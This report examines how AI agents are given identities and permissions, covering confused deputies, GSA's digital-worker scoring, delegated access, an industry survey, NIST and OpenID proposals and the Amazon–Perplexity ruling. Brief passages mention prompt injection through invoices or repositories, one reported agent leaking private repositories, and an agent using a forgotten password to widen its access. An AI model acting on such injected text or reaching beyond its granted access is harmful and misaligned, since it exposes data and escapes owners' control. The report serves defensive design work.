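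Hardy preferred a design that uses capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging notes would give the compiler a capability for the notes file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because the user never had one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems are fundamentally different from ordinary access control.

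An AI agent with its own account can be in the same position as the compiler. Suppose an agent can read payroll records because it reconciles salary payments, and a clerk who can't open those records asks it why a colleague was paid late. The agent may look up the answer and include the colleague's salary. Every permission check would succeed, but the clerk would learn something the firm meant to withhold. In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security company Semgrep argues that AI agents will create confused deputies on a far greater scale than older software did.

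One response is to let the agent open only what both it and the clerk may open. This is a form of delegated access, in which an agent acts under its own identity with limited rights that a named person has given it. The rule would have protected Tymshare's bills, but it would have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because users had no right to change the statistics file. An agent that does some work for itself and some for other people therefore needs both its own permissions and theirs, and a reliable way to apply the right set to each step.

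### Credentials that expire by themselves

Another weakness of service accounts is that people are afraid to change their passwords. Workload identity addresses this by giving each running program its own credential, which is usually short-lived and cryptographically checked. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a widely used system of this kind called SPIFFE. When a program starts, an identity service checks properties of the running process and issues a certificate or token that soon expires. The program keeps requesting new ones for as long as it runs.

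A short-lived credential removes the need to store a permanent password. A thief who copies one can use it only briefly. The credential also expires after the program shuts down, which gives the program's access an end date that service accounts lacked.

The credential proves which process is making a request. It doesn't show that the request is sensible, and it doesn't set the program's permissions. A firm could issue a new credential every hour to a program that can delete the entire ledger, and the program would be easy to identify but still have far too much access.

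### Software robots as "digital workers"

In the late 2010s, organisations began to use software that didn't fit neatly into either type of account. Robotic process automation (RPA) handles repetitive office tasks such as copying figures from one system to another. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides technology and other services to federal agencies, compares it to an Excel macro in its *RPA Playbook*. The software works by "mimicking user interactions", according to the CIO Council's *Robotic Process Automation in Federal Agencies*. Because a robot uses the same screens as a clerk, it often needs the same kind of login.

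Agencies started using the robots before the rules for them were settled. Route Fifty's *RPA sees real deployment, but lacks standards* (2018) reported that NASA had deployed its first robot a little over a year earlier and that the Food and Drug Administration already had 17 in use. GSA issued a security guide for them in March 2019, according to the version history in its *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023).

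Two months later, M-19-17 set a policy for the whole civilian government. Vought told agencies to manage the identities of devices, software robots and AI so that each was "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". Agencies also had to be able to issue, update, revoke and destroy the credentials for these identities. An agency should then be able to tell from its records which robot changed a file and shut out that robot without disabling anything else. The policy is still in use, and OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026) cites it.

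M-19-17 groups robots with devices and other "non-person entities" and doesn't call them workers. UiPath, a robot vendor, compared them with staff in its account of the memorandum, *U.S. Government Continues to Pave the Way for Robotic Process Automation*. It interprets the memorandum as making secure work by a robot as important as secure work by government employees. By January 2021 GSA had adopted similar language. In *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce?*, Medved and Myers (2021) define digital workers as automated software that performs business tasks much as a human user would, using AI or other autonomous decision-making.

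GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021) shows that software robots fitted neither of the existing categories well. Some agencies adapted the process for human staff, which left them with irrelevant fields, such as the location of the robot's workstation, and no field for the person who looked after the robot. Other agencies ran robots on service, system or group accounts, which made the robots harder to distinguish from other software.

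GSA recommends assigning two people to each digital worker, a sponsor and a custodian. The sponsor, who must be a federal employee, answers for the digital worker's compliance with the rules, oversees who has access to it and appoints the custodian. The custodian, who may be a contractor, runs it from day to day, changes its passwords and monitors the data that goes in and out. GSA also says the custodian should have about the same level of access as the digital worker, which makes custodians less likely to use the software to reach files they couldn't open themselves.

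### How GSA matched checks to impact

The amount of checking depends on a six-part score. The last column of the table applies this score to a hypothetical agency's version of the invoice agent. The agent works unattended on the internal network with ordinary business data, its output affects outside suppliers, and a manager approves its proposals.

| Factor | Range of points | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
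| Works without a person watching | 0–10 | 10 |
| Most sensitive data it can reach | 0–90 | 5 |
| Connection to internal and external networks | 0–10 | 5 |
| Effect of its output | 5–90 | 25 |
| Account privileges | 0–40 | 10 |
| Acts on its own conclusions | 0–10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **5–250** | **60** |

A score of up to 35 is low impact, 36 to 55 is moderate, 56 to 90 is high, and above 90 is critical. The sponsor and custodian must confirm their responsibility every year at the moderate and high levels, and every six months at the critical level. For critical digital workers, GSA also suggests a senior technology or security official as sponsor. The current version, from April 2025, also requires stronger logins at higher levels and includes steps for monitoring digital workers and closing their accounts. Agencies may decide that a low-impact digital worker needs no identity of its own.

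With 60 points, the invoice agent is high impact. If the manager stopped approving its proposals, the score would rise only to 65 and the level would stay the same. But if the agent could read personal data, such as sole traders' home addresses, the score would rise to 110 and the agent would become critical. GSA therefore bases the amount of oversight mainly on what the software can reach and whom it can affect, with acting without human review accounting for at most 10 of the 250 points.

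A few points can still matter near a boundary. In one of GSA's examples, a digital worker that gathered public COVID-19 data for a map scored exactly 35, so it didn't need its own identity. If it had acted on its findings after a person reviewed them, it would have scored 40 and needed a sponsor.

Under GSA's playbook, an agency uses the score only if the software counts as a "worker", and the software's potential impact then determines how many checks it gets. GSA's definition covers software that makes autonomous decisions. A fixed script doesn't qualify, even if it can delete the same records, and a simple rules-based robot might not either, although M-19-17 covers both. The playbook is only advice, so it shows what GSA recommended but doesn't establish what agencies did.

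### How much of the neglect came from the category

Much of the neglect of service accounts can be explained simply by weak protection for all users. In early Unix, people's files were exposed too. Ritchie reports that essentially all commands used to create files that anyone could read and change. Because this lack of protection applied to everyone, it can't have come from a special attitude to programs. Organisations may also have neglected service accounts because they thought of programs as equipment and not as staff.

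Missing technology explains more. Tymshare's staff understood what had gone wrong with the compiler, but their operating system gave them no good way to separate the compiler's two sources of permission. Similarly, without a system that issued credentials automatically, a firm would have struggled to replace a program's password every hour.

Organisations also had reason to fear that removing a program's access would break something. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that suddenly withdrawing access can severely disrupt a user. A person who loses access will complain and explain what they were doing, but a program may fail, perhaps months later when the annual accounts are due. By then, nobody may connect the failure with the change.

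Reviewing these accounts also takes time. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 non-human identities for every human one in companies. At that ratio, a firm with 1,000 staff accounts would have 144,000 non-human ones. Spending five minutes a year on each would take 12,000 hours, or the time of six or seven full-time employees. Even a firm that thought of its programs as staff could hardly review them all by hand, as it does its staff.

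None of this explains why so many accounts had no owner. Recording a name and a purpose when creating an account takes about a minute, needs no new technology and can't break anything. Organisations keep such records for employees because they have to pay them, and no similar need arises for a program. The category probably had the most influence here. M-19-17 has the same imbalance, with six numbered requirements for the cards that people carry and one for the identities of devices and automated software.

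This conclusion rests on a few operating systems and the policies of one government. Developers in a hurry also leave many things besides accounts undocumented. But if the conclusion is right, calling a program a "worker" would help mainly by prompting someone to ask who its manager is. It would do less to narrow the program's permissions, which takes technical work whatever the program is called.

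### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

A script's code shows what access it needs, so a developer can read a backup program, see that it opens one folder and writes to one disk, and grant exactly those permissions. An AI agent, however, chooses its steps while it works. An agent resolving disputed invoices for a firm may need the delivery record in one case and the contract or an old email in another.

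Suppose the agent might need any of ten sources, but a typical dispute requires only two. If the firm grants permanent access to all ten, the agent has five times the access it needs for most disputes, but with access to only two, it will often lack a source it needs. Least privilege still applies, but nobody can work out the right permissions in advance.

Testing an agent is also less reassuring than testing a script. A script that handles an invoice correctly today will normally handle the same invoice correctly tomorrow, but an agent may not, because an AI model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. Otsuka and colleagues therefore argue that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. GSA's playbook relies on the older assumption that programs behave predictably. It describes its checks, which include a code review, as confirming that a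 digital worker "will only act as programmed". An agent's behaviour can also change when its supplier updates the model, even if the firm hasn't changed its own code.

The confused deputy problem is also harder to solve with AI agents. Tymshare's compiler accepted a file name from a user and did one thing with it. An agent reads invoices, emails and web pages, any of which may contain text that it treats as an instruction. Someone with no account at the firm could therefore influence how the agent uses its permissions.

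Fixed programs can surprise their owners too, so the difference is one of degree. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its developers wrote it and became wrong only when the company gave it wider permissions. But the company could at least have examined every place where the compiler wrote a file, while no complete list of such places exists for an agent. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) call for "action control", which governs what a system does at the moment it acts, in addition to control over the data it can read. For the invoice agent, that could mean checking each payment against the order and the supplier's usual bank details before the money leaves, even though the agent's account has permission to schedule it.

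## What identity do AI agents get today, and what access comes with it?

AI agents work under a person's login, a shared service account, a workload identity or a dedicated identity with delegated access. None of these is standard, and many companies use more than one. The identity an agent works under largely determines what it can access, whatever people call the agent.

### The four arrangements

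| | Where permissions come from | What the log records | How the firm withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own login | Everything the person may do | The person's name | Changes the person's password or ends their sessions, which also interrupts the person |
| Shared service account | Everything that any program on the account has needed | The account's name, whichever program acted | Disables the account, which stops every program that uses it |
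| Workload identity | Rules that an administrator sets for that program | The program that acted | Stops issuing credentials, and the current one soon expires |
| Dedicated identity with delegated access | The rights that a named person passes on, within the agent's own limits | Both the person and the agent | Cancels the delegation or removes the agent's identity, and the person keeps working |

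Agents get a person's login in two main ways, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some people give the agent their passwords, and others run it on their own computer, where it works inside their user account. Either way, the agent impersonates the person. If an agent using a finance manager's login changes a supplier's bank details, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent or the manager did it.

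In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, South (2025) calls the result a "black hole" for accountability. The problem is worse with agents that click through websites like a person, because they bypass the controls services place on programs.

A person can also give an agent a token, a piece of data that proves it has permission to use a service. The person can cancel a token without changing their password, but a token may give the agent far more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers store code in projects called repositories. One common type of token lets an agent use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. A programmer with 50 repositories who wants a bug fixed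 in one of them also exposes the other 49. The paper also cites a report of an agent that followed a malicious instruction in a public repository, read its user's private repositories and published them.

The weaknesses of shared service accounts are decades old. If the invoice agent shares an account with the monthly payroll export, it can read the payroll, and no one can tell from the log which program read it. Programs often log in with an API key, a fixed string that works like a password. NIST warns that a key doesn't prove who is using it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

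A workload identity distinguishes the invoice agent from the backup program, but it doesn't necessarily identify the person who asked for the work. If 30 people use the agent, the log may show only that the agent opened a file. South also recommends adding details to the identity, such as the agent's underlying model and version, because an agent's behaviour can vary. A firm could then block payments by a version it hasn't tested.

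Delegated access usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of a person's access without their password. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The manager logs in and approves the agent for a particular kind of work.
2. The company's authorisation server gives the agent a token that names both the manager and the agent, lists what the agent may do and sets an expiry time.
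3. The agent presents the token whenever it asks the finance system to do something.
4. The finance system checks the token, allows or refuses the step, and records both names.

Cancelling the token may not be enough if an attacker has taken over the agent. South distinguishes between revoking an agent's current access and removing its identity, because an agent that stays registered remains a threat. Revocation is also harder if the agent has passed some of its rights to other agents, since the cancellation has to reach all of them. One safeguard is to limit how many operations a token allows. If a token allows only 200 invoice lookups, an attacker can't do much more damage with it after the 200th, even if the cancellation arrives late.

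*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined six open-source agents, including widely used ones such as OpenAI's Codex, and found no identity management in any of them. The three coding agents in the group did ask users to approve sensitive actions, so an agent can have some human oversight without an identity that separates its actions from its user's.

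### What delegation removes

Sets make the difference between impersonation and delegation easier to see. Suppose the finance manager has 40 permissions, from reading invoices to approving staff expenses. The invoice agent's own account has six:

- reading invoices
- reading purchase orders
- reading supplier records
- emailing suppliers
- scheduling routine payments
- reading the payroll

The agent has six permissions. The manager has all of them except payroll, which is left over from an earlier project. Today's task is to match new invoices to purchase orders and flag discrepancies, so the agent needs only the permissions to read invoices, orders and supplier records.

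Call the manager's permissions P_user, the agent's own permissions P_agent and the permissions the task needs P_task. Under impersonation, the agent holds P_user. Under well-designed delegation, it holds:

P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task

The symbol ∩ means "in common", so the agent gets only the permissions that appear in all three sets.

| How the agent runs | Rule | Permissions it holds | Permissions it doesn't need |
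|---|---|---|---|
| Under the manager's login | P_user | 40 | 37 |
| Under its own account, with no link to the manager | P_agent | 6 | 3 |
| With delegation that ignores the task | P_user ∩ P_agent | 5 | 2 |
| With delegation limited to the task | P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task | 3 | 0 |

Each limit prevents a different problem. The agent's limit keeps it away from staff expenses and most of the manager's other work. The manager's limit removes the payroll permission, which avoids the confused deputy problem. The task limit removes emails and payments. A fraudster could still mislead the agent by hiding an instruction in a fake invoice, but the agent couldn't schedule a payment during this task.

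The same rule applies when agents pass work to other agents. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a paper on the security of such chains, describes it as an established constraint that an agent can receive only the authority that every earlier link in the chain allows. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to check suppliers' addresses and passes on only the permission to read supplier records, the second agent has only that one permission for the job, even if its own account has 20.

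Naming the manager and the agent in a token doesn't apply these limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from narrowing the permissions at each step. A token could name both the manager and the agent and still list all 40 permissions. The log would identify both, but the agent's access would be as broad as under impersonation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) requires an authorisation system to check both that a valid delegation exists and that the action falls within its scope.

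Working out P_task is the hardest part because an agent chooses its steps as it works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the agent compare the plans that would do the job well enough and consider how much access each requires. For example, the invoice agent could explain a mismatch by reading the purchase order instead of searching the buyer's whole mailbox.

If an authorization system grants an agent too little access, the agent has to keep asking for more, which leads to approval fatigue. If the system relies on the wording of a request, an attacker who can alter that wording may get more access than the user intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging such systems by how often they wrongly refuse access and how much they burden users, as well as by how many attacks they stop.

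*Authorization Architectures* also shows why the number of permissions is a crude measure of access. A permission to schedule payments could cover any supplier and any amount, or only known suppliers and sums below £500. Each version counts as one permission, but the second is far safer.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for giving people permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a system can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The paper concludes that this is feasible but not yet ready for general use. If the paper is right, employees have standing access partly because task-by-task permissions are impractical for people, and a firm that gives an agent the same access because it is an "employee" adopts a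 compromise it may not need.

The formula also assumes the agent has one user. According to South, no popular protocol supports an agent that works for several people with different permissions. This is a particular problem for agents that firms treat as teammates, such as the one Qadri and colleagues found in team chats. An agent limited to the permissions that everyone in the chat shares may be unable to do its job, but one that can use anyone's permissions could reveal one member's files to the rest.

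### What companies say they do

The most detailed figures come from *The Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), which reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in computer security, ran the survey. Aembit, which sells software for managing the identities and access of AI agents, paid for it and co-wrote the questions. Aembit benefits if companies think their current arrangements are inadequate, though the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data.

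| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What identity does an agent act under? (several answers possible) | Application or workload identity | 52% |
| | Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| | Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| | A human user's identity | 31% |
| | Unsure | 12% |
| What typically determines its access? | Preset rules or automation logic | 25% |
| | The permissions of the person making the request | 23% |
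| | The agent's own permissions | 18% |
| | A shared or generic account | 11% |
| | Nothing explicitly limits it | 4% |
| | Unsure | 16% |

If the people who were unsure chose nothing else, the rest named an average of 1.8 identity arrangements each. So a typical company can't be classified as treating agents like users or like services.

An agent with its own identity doesn't always get its own permissions. Of the respondents, 36% said agents had their own identity, while 18% said an agent's own permissions typically determined its access. This gap may arise partly because respondents could choose several answers to the identity question. But some agents may also have their own name in the log while a person's permissions or a general rule still determines what they can do.

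The heading "Most AI Agents Do Not Operate as Distinct Identities" in Baron's report overstates the data. The survey counted respondents at companies, not agents, so a company with 500 agents on workload identities and one on a shared account would count once in each row. A workload identity can also distinguish an agent from people and other programs.

### Whether the survey links identity to excess access

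In the survey, 74% of respondents agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need, including 53% who agreed only "somewhat". These figures reflect opinion, because nobody compared the agents' permissions with their tasks. Some answers may reflect plans or general impressions, since 18% of respondents said their organisation used no AI agents.

Baron's report describes reliance on human and shared accounts as a "plausible explanation" for the concern about excess access, which is reasonable given how those accounts work. But the report includes no table comparing excess access across identity types, so the published results can't show whether companies that run agents under human logins report more of it than companies that use dedicated identities.

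Even the original responses might be too few to settle this. About 71 respondents reported human identities and 82 reported dedicated ones, but some reported both and would have to be left out of the comparison. If that left 60 people in each group, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Even a clear difference would concern types of account, not whether people think of an agent as a tool, an employee or a contractor. The survey's closest evidence on that question is that 63% of respondents agreed that different teams describe AI agents inconsistently, while 64% agreed that their policies explicitly distinguish agents from human users. A company can therefore have a clear written rule even if its finance team calls an agent a colleague and its security team calls it a machine identity.

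When teams disagree about what an agent is, its access probably depends most on how the person who sets up its account describes it. That person could be on any of several teams. Respondents most often named security as the team mainly responsible for agents' identity and access (28%), followed by development or engineering (21%) and IT (19%). Another 9% named a specialist identity team, and 9% said there was no clear owner. A study that asked a random employee how they think of the agent could easily miss the person whose view affects its permissions.

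### Logs, withdrawal and blame

The survey's best-known figure, that 68% of organisations can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, appears in the title of its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). In Baron's report, the 68% are all those who couldn't make the distinction "very clearly", which might include some who could usually tell an agent from a person. In another question, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them. The evidence suggests that many companies have imperfect logs, but it doesn't show that two thirds are completely unable to tell who did what.

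Asked how they would stop an agent, 49% of respondents said they would disable its identity, 49% said they would cancel its active sessions, and 42% said they would shut down the computing environment it runs in. Shutting down the environment is blunt, but it can make sense when an agent shares a login, because the other programs on the account can keep working. Only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly withdraw an agent's access if it misbehaved.

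Human oversight of some kind was more common than any single identity arrangement. 59% of respondents reported policy restrictions on sensitive actions, and 53% reported human approval or review of them. A company could have these checks whether the agent used a manager's login or its own account, so the type of account is a poor guide to how closely people supervise the agent.

At some respondents' companies, the log probably names one person while the company holds another team responsible for what the agent did. Asked who is mainly responsible when an agent does something unintended, 28% of respondents said security or IT, 25% said developers and 18% said the business or product owner. Only 6% said the person who set the agent to work. Yet 31% said that agents act under human identities, in which case the log would usually name a user.

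### What the OpenID Foundation and NIST propose

South's white paper, published in October 2025, sets out four models for an agent's identity:

- **Enhanced service account.** The agent has a workload identity with extra details, such as its model, supplier and version. South expects this to be the most common approach in companies in the near term.
- **Delegated user sub-identity.** The agent has an identity of its own, but it comes from a particular user's session and depends on that user's authority.
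- **Federated trust.** Organisations agree on how to verify each other's agents, so that an agent can work across company boundaries without one central authority.
- **Sovereign and portable identity.** The agent has a globally unique identifier and its own cryptographic keys, which it can use to identify itself directly to others.

The invoice agent would need only an enhanced service account or a delegated sub-identity as long as it works only inside the firm. The other two models become relevant if it deals directly with suppliers' agents, because a supplier can't inspect the firm's computers to check which program is running.

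The white paper also uses several of the familiar categories. It compares an agent to an ordinary client application when discussing connections to other software, and to a service when describing the enhanced service account. According to the white paper, the firm treats an agent it is retiring as "a non-human employee". The firm closes the agent's identity, tells every connected system to remove its access, and transfers or shuts down anything it owns. Here the employee comparison leads to stricter controls because it adds the exit process that service accounts usually lacked.

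People may also expect more precise controls than their companies have. In a March response to NIST, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that both users and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. For example, a manager may believe that an agent can see only this month's invoices when its token gives it access to the whole finance folder. The manager's idea of the agent would then be a poor predictor of its access, even if the manager had personally approved that access.

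NIST began its own project in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The agency asked for comments on how to identify agents, limit their access, link them to the people they work for and record what they do. One question was how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. Another was whether a user is allowed to see an answer an agent has compiled from several sources, since the combination may be more sensitive than each source alone.

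The project covers agents within companies and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Even so, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

NIST's August post drew on those comments. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system that operates it. The post argues that most of the problems are old ones, such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and overly broad roles, but that agents make broad access more dangerous because they work quickly and may try unexpected routes to a goal. For instance, an agent could find a forgotten password and use it to gain more access.

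In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. In October, it published a second post on agents, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In mid-November, the page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses to mean AI.) The centre had published a summary of the comments, but not the practical guide that the concept paper describes as the final goal. Companies are therefore choosing identities for their agents without a worked example from NIST.

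### The account type and the label

Changing an agent's account type automatically changes its access. If the firm moves the invoice agent from the manager's login to its own account, the agent's permissions fall from 40 to six, even if everyone still calls it a tool. If the firm instead gives the agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart but leaves it under the manager's login, the agent keeps all 40 permissions.

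A label can change an agent's access only if it affects how someone chooses the agent's account or decides what that account may do. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues suggests that labels have little or no effect on the authority people recommend, but its participants didn't set up an account. The Cloud Security Alliance survey recorded which types of account companies chose, but didn't test why.

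If labels do affect this choice, seeing an agent as a tool could lead to much wider access than seeing it as an employee, the opposite of what many people would expect. Someone who sees it as a tool may not think to give it an account, because a spreadsheet doesn't have one, and may run it under their own login, with all 40 permissions. Someone who sees it as an employee is more likely to expect it to have its own account, which at least raises the question of what it should be able to do. The difference would shrink if the administrator then copied the permissions of a human accounts clerk.

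Developers may give agents an existing login more because it is convenient than because they think of the agent as a tool or a colleague. NIST notes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, and that many developers prefer to run agents on their own computers. In the survey, 27% of respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's login takes at least four days of engineering work.

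## Should an agent be managed as a tool, an employee, a contractor or something new?

No familiar category fits an AI agent completely, but a firm can combine controls from several. It can onboard an agent like an employee, set an end date as it would for a contractor, and still hold people responsible for the results, as it does with a tool. The safest way to choose controls is to start with what the agent can do and how much harm a mistake would cause. The categories are still useful because each comes with controls that a firm might otherwise forget.

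### The employee view

Companies that sell human resources software are among the strongest advocates of treating agents as employees. Workday's *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake* recommends giving each agent a job description, a human manager and performance targets. It compares the agent's access to a new employee's badge, which opens the front door and perhaps one floor but not the server room. Treating an agent as an employee therefore doesn't have to mean giving it broad access.

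isolved's *An AI Agent’s First Day* argues that installed software either works or is broken, whereas a firm can govern a worker from the first day. It wants each agent to have a name, a start date and a defined role, in the same system as the staff records. This would address a real weakness, since many service accounts ended up with no owner and no end date. It could also help firms to switch agents off. JumpCloud's *HR for Agents* cites a report in which 55% of organisations had no central way to shut down their agents, and 33% could only do it one system at a time. All three companies sell management software, so they benefit if firms take this advice.

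Managers rely on qualities in employees that software lacks. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (Spinellis, 2026) points out that employees gradually acquire judgement and knowledge of the organisation, while an agent doesn't normally do so or reliably remember past work. An agent is also less likely to question a foolish instruction. O'Reilly's *Posthuman* describes agents that work perfectly but carry out a bad plan. Suppose a finance director tells the team to pay every overdue invoice before the year ends. A clerk would probably ask whether that includes the disputed ones, but an agent might simply pay them. A monthly performance review would come too late to prevent the payments, and the agent has no career that a bad review could harm.

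Calling an agent an "AI employee" may have a drawback, since managers at firms with agents on their organisation charts caught fewer errors in an "AI employee's" work. The label may also bring little benefit. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues report that humanising AI doesn't meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt it, though leaders often hope it will make AI feel less foreign to staff.

Ferrazzi and Smith reply that firms should take teammate language more seriously instead of abandoning it, and give agents clear standards and owners. But a firm can set standards and assign owners without calling agents teammates. JumpCloud, for example, borrows the human resources process, in which someone scopes, tracks and ends each deployment, but insists that agents are not people and that the IT department should manage them.

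Even a staff-style record can leave responsibility for an agent unclear. *When HR Agents Ship, Someone Has to Carry the Pager* (2026) describes an agent that needs performance history, pay bands and managers' notes to draft promotion recommendations. IT may permit access to all of these without anyone taking responsibility for the agent's purpose. The record should name both the person who approves the agent and the person who reviews its difficult cases, since they may be different people.

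### The tool view

People who see agents as tools argue that only people can answer for results. A clerk who sends out a wrong total can't blame the spreadsheet. Spinellis argues more generally that managers delegate the execution of a task but not their accountability for it. Airline pilots, for example, routinely hand well-defined parts of a flight to the autopilot.

An agent's user may be responsible for steps they could not foresee. A clerk can inspect a spreadsheet's formulas, but a manager whose agent took 400 steps overnight can't easily reconstruct why it took each one. Ferrazzi and Smith think the tool model suits narrow, repeatable tasks but becomes inadequate as an agent gains autonomy. O'Reilly argues that agents combine the unpredictability of people with the reach of software. If a firm holds the user responsible for everything the agent does, a junior clerk could take the blame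 for a supplier's faulty model or an administrator's careless permissions.

Defenders of the tool view can reply that it only rules out blaming the software, and doesn't require the last person who touched the agent to take all the blame. When a factory press injures someone, the owner can ask whether the operator, the maintenance team or the manufacturer was at fault. A firm can likewise hold the administrator responsible for an agent's permissions and the clerk responsible for the invoices they approved. This is a good reply, but it means that a firm that calls an agent a tool still has to decide which people are responsible for what.

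### A court calls a shopping agent a tool

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows how a category can affect access. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

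Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation on 9 March 2026. Chesney issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems while the case continues.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the court read that word to mean a person. It held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On this view, it was the shopper who accessed Amazon, using the Assistant.

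Perplexity is a company, and the law counts companies as persons, so the label alone did not decide the case. The court also had to consider whether Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Assistant takes screenshots of the shopper's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. If Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly, the result might have been different.

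Perplexity likened the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon noted that Perplexity had also described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges relied on the route the data took, without choosing between these comparisons.

The ruling doesn't mean a user's agent always has the user's access. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners need to set terms for "potentially destructive" agents, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

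Amazon then turned to contract law. It blocked Muse, a Meta shopping agent, for breaching Amazon's conditions of use, and soon afterwards, on 21 September, filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared such agents to food delivery apps. A delivery app is a separate business, so a restaurant can refuse to work with it even if the customer wants the meal. Under that comparison, an agent needs more than the shopper's permission to use Amazon's store. There seems to have been no further ruling in the Perplexity case by early December.

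JPMorgan has taken a similar position without relying on a category. The bank announced on 13 October that it will not let outside agents log in with customers' credentials (Brown, 2026, *The Insider Problem*). An agent can still see some data, such as a balance, through an approved connector, but it can't send money. JPMorgan is also testing its own agent for moving customers' money, so it has a commercial reason as well as a security one to exclude outside agents.

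### The contractor view

A firm hires a contractor when it wants an outsider's skill for a particular job but doesn't want to direct every step or give the outsider unrestricted access. Many firms are in this position with AI agents. Ferrazzi and Smith give the example of a procurement agent that handles a whole purchase against targets for cost, quality and risk, and asks a person to approve the consequential decisions. Hala Jalwan, whose start-up Rivio.ai sells procurement agents to do work that firms used to outsource, told them that the human role becomes "more managerial, not less important".

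The contractor view has the least research behind it. Wiles and colleagues didn't test a contractor label, and perhaps nobody has. The arguments for treating agents as contractors therefore rest mainly on how firms treat human contractors and the kinds of mistakes agents make.

A firm can apply this view to its contract with the agent's supplier, to how it manages the agent, or to both. Two law firms focus on the supplier contract. Faegre Drinker (2026) suggests selling agents as part of a service, or changing the software contract to reduce the risk of poor performance. It reasons that vendors who promise transformative efficiency should accept terms that match. Mayer Brown (2026) covers performance levels, dependence on the supplier and planning for the end of the contract.

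At least one small vendor supplies agents on contractor-like terms. *Hired like staff. Managed like staff* describes a fixed term, typically 90 days, with agreed outcomes, caps and rules for handling data. The vendor calls its agents "interim employees", so a firm could apply a contractor's controls to an agent it labels an employee. The page is an advertisement and contains no evidence that the arrangement works.

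### Contractor controls in practice

Take the contractor version of the invoice agent, which has to clear 3,000 overdue invoices by 31 March. A firm that managed it as a careful client manages a contractor would do the following:

1. **Appoint a sponsor.** A finance manager defines the job, answers questions about it and can stop it.
2. **Write the scope.** The agent may match the listed invoices to orders and query the suppliers on the list. It may not change the live ledger.
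3. **Create access for the job.** An administrator opens an account that can reach only those invoices and orders, and sets it to expire.
4. **Control changes.** If the agent turns out to need old emails, the sponsor decides whether to extend its access, and records why.
5. **Inspect before accepting.** The sponsor tests the results against an agreed standard before anyone copies them into the ledger.
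6. **Close the job.** The administrator removes the account, cancels any remaining credentials and checks what happened to copies of the data.

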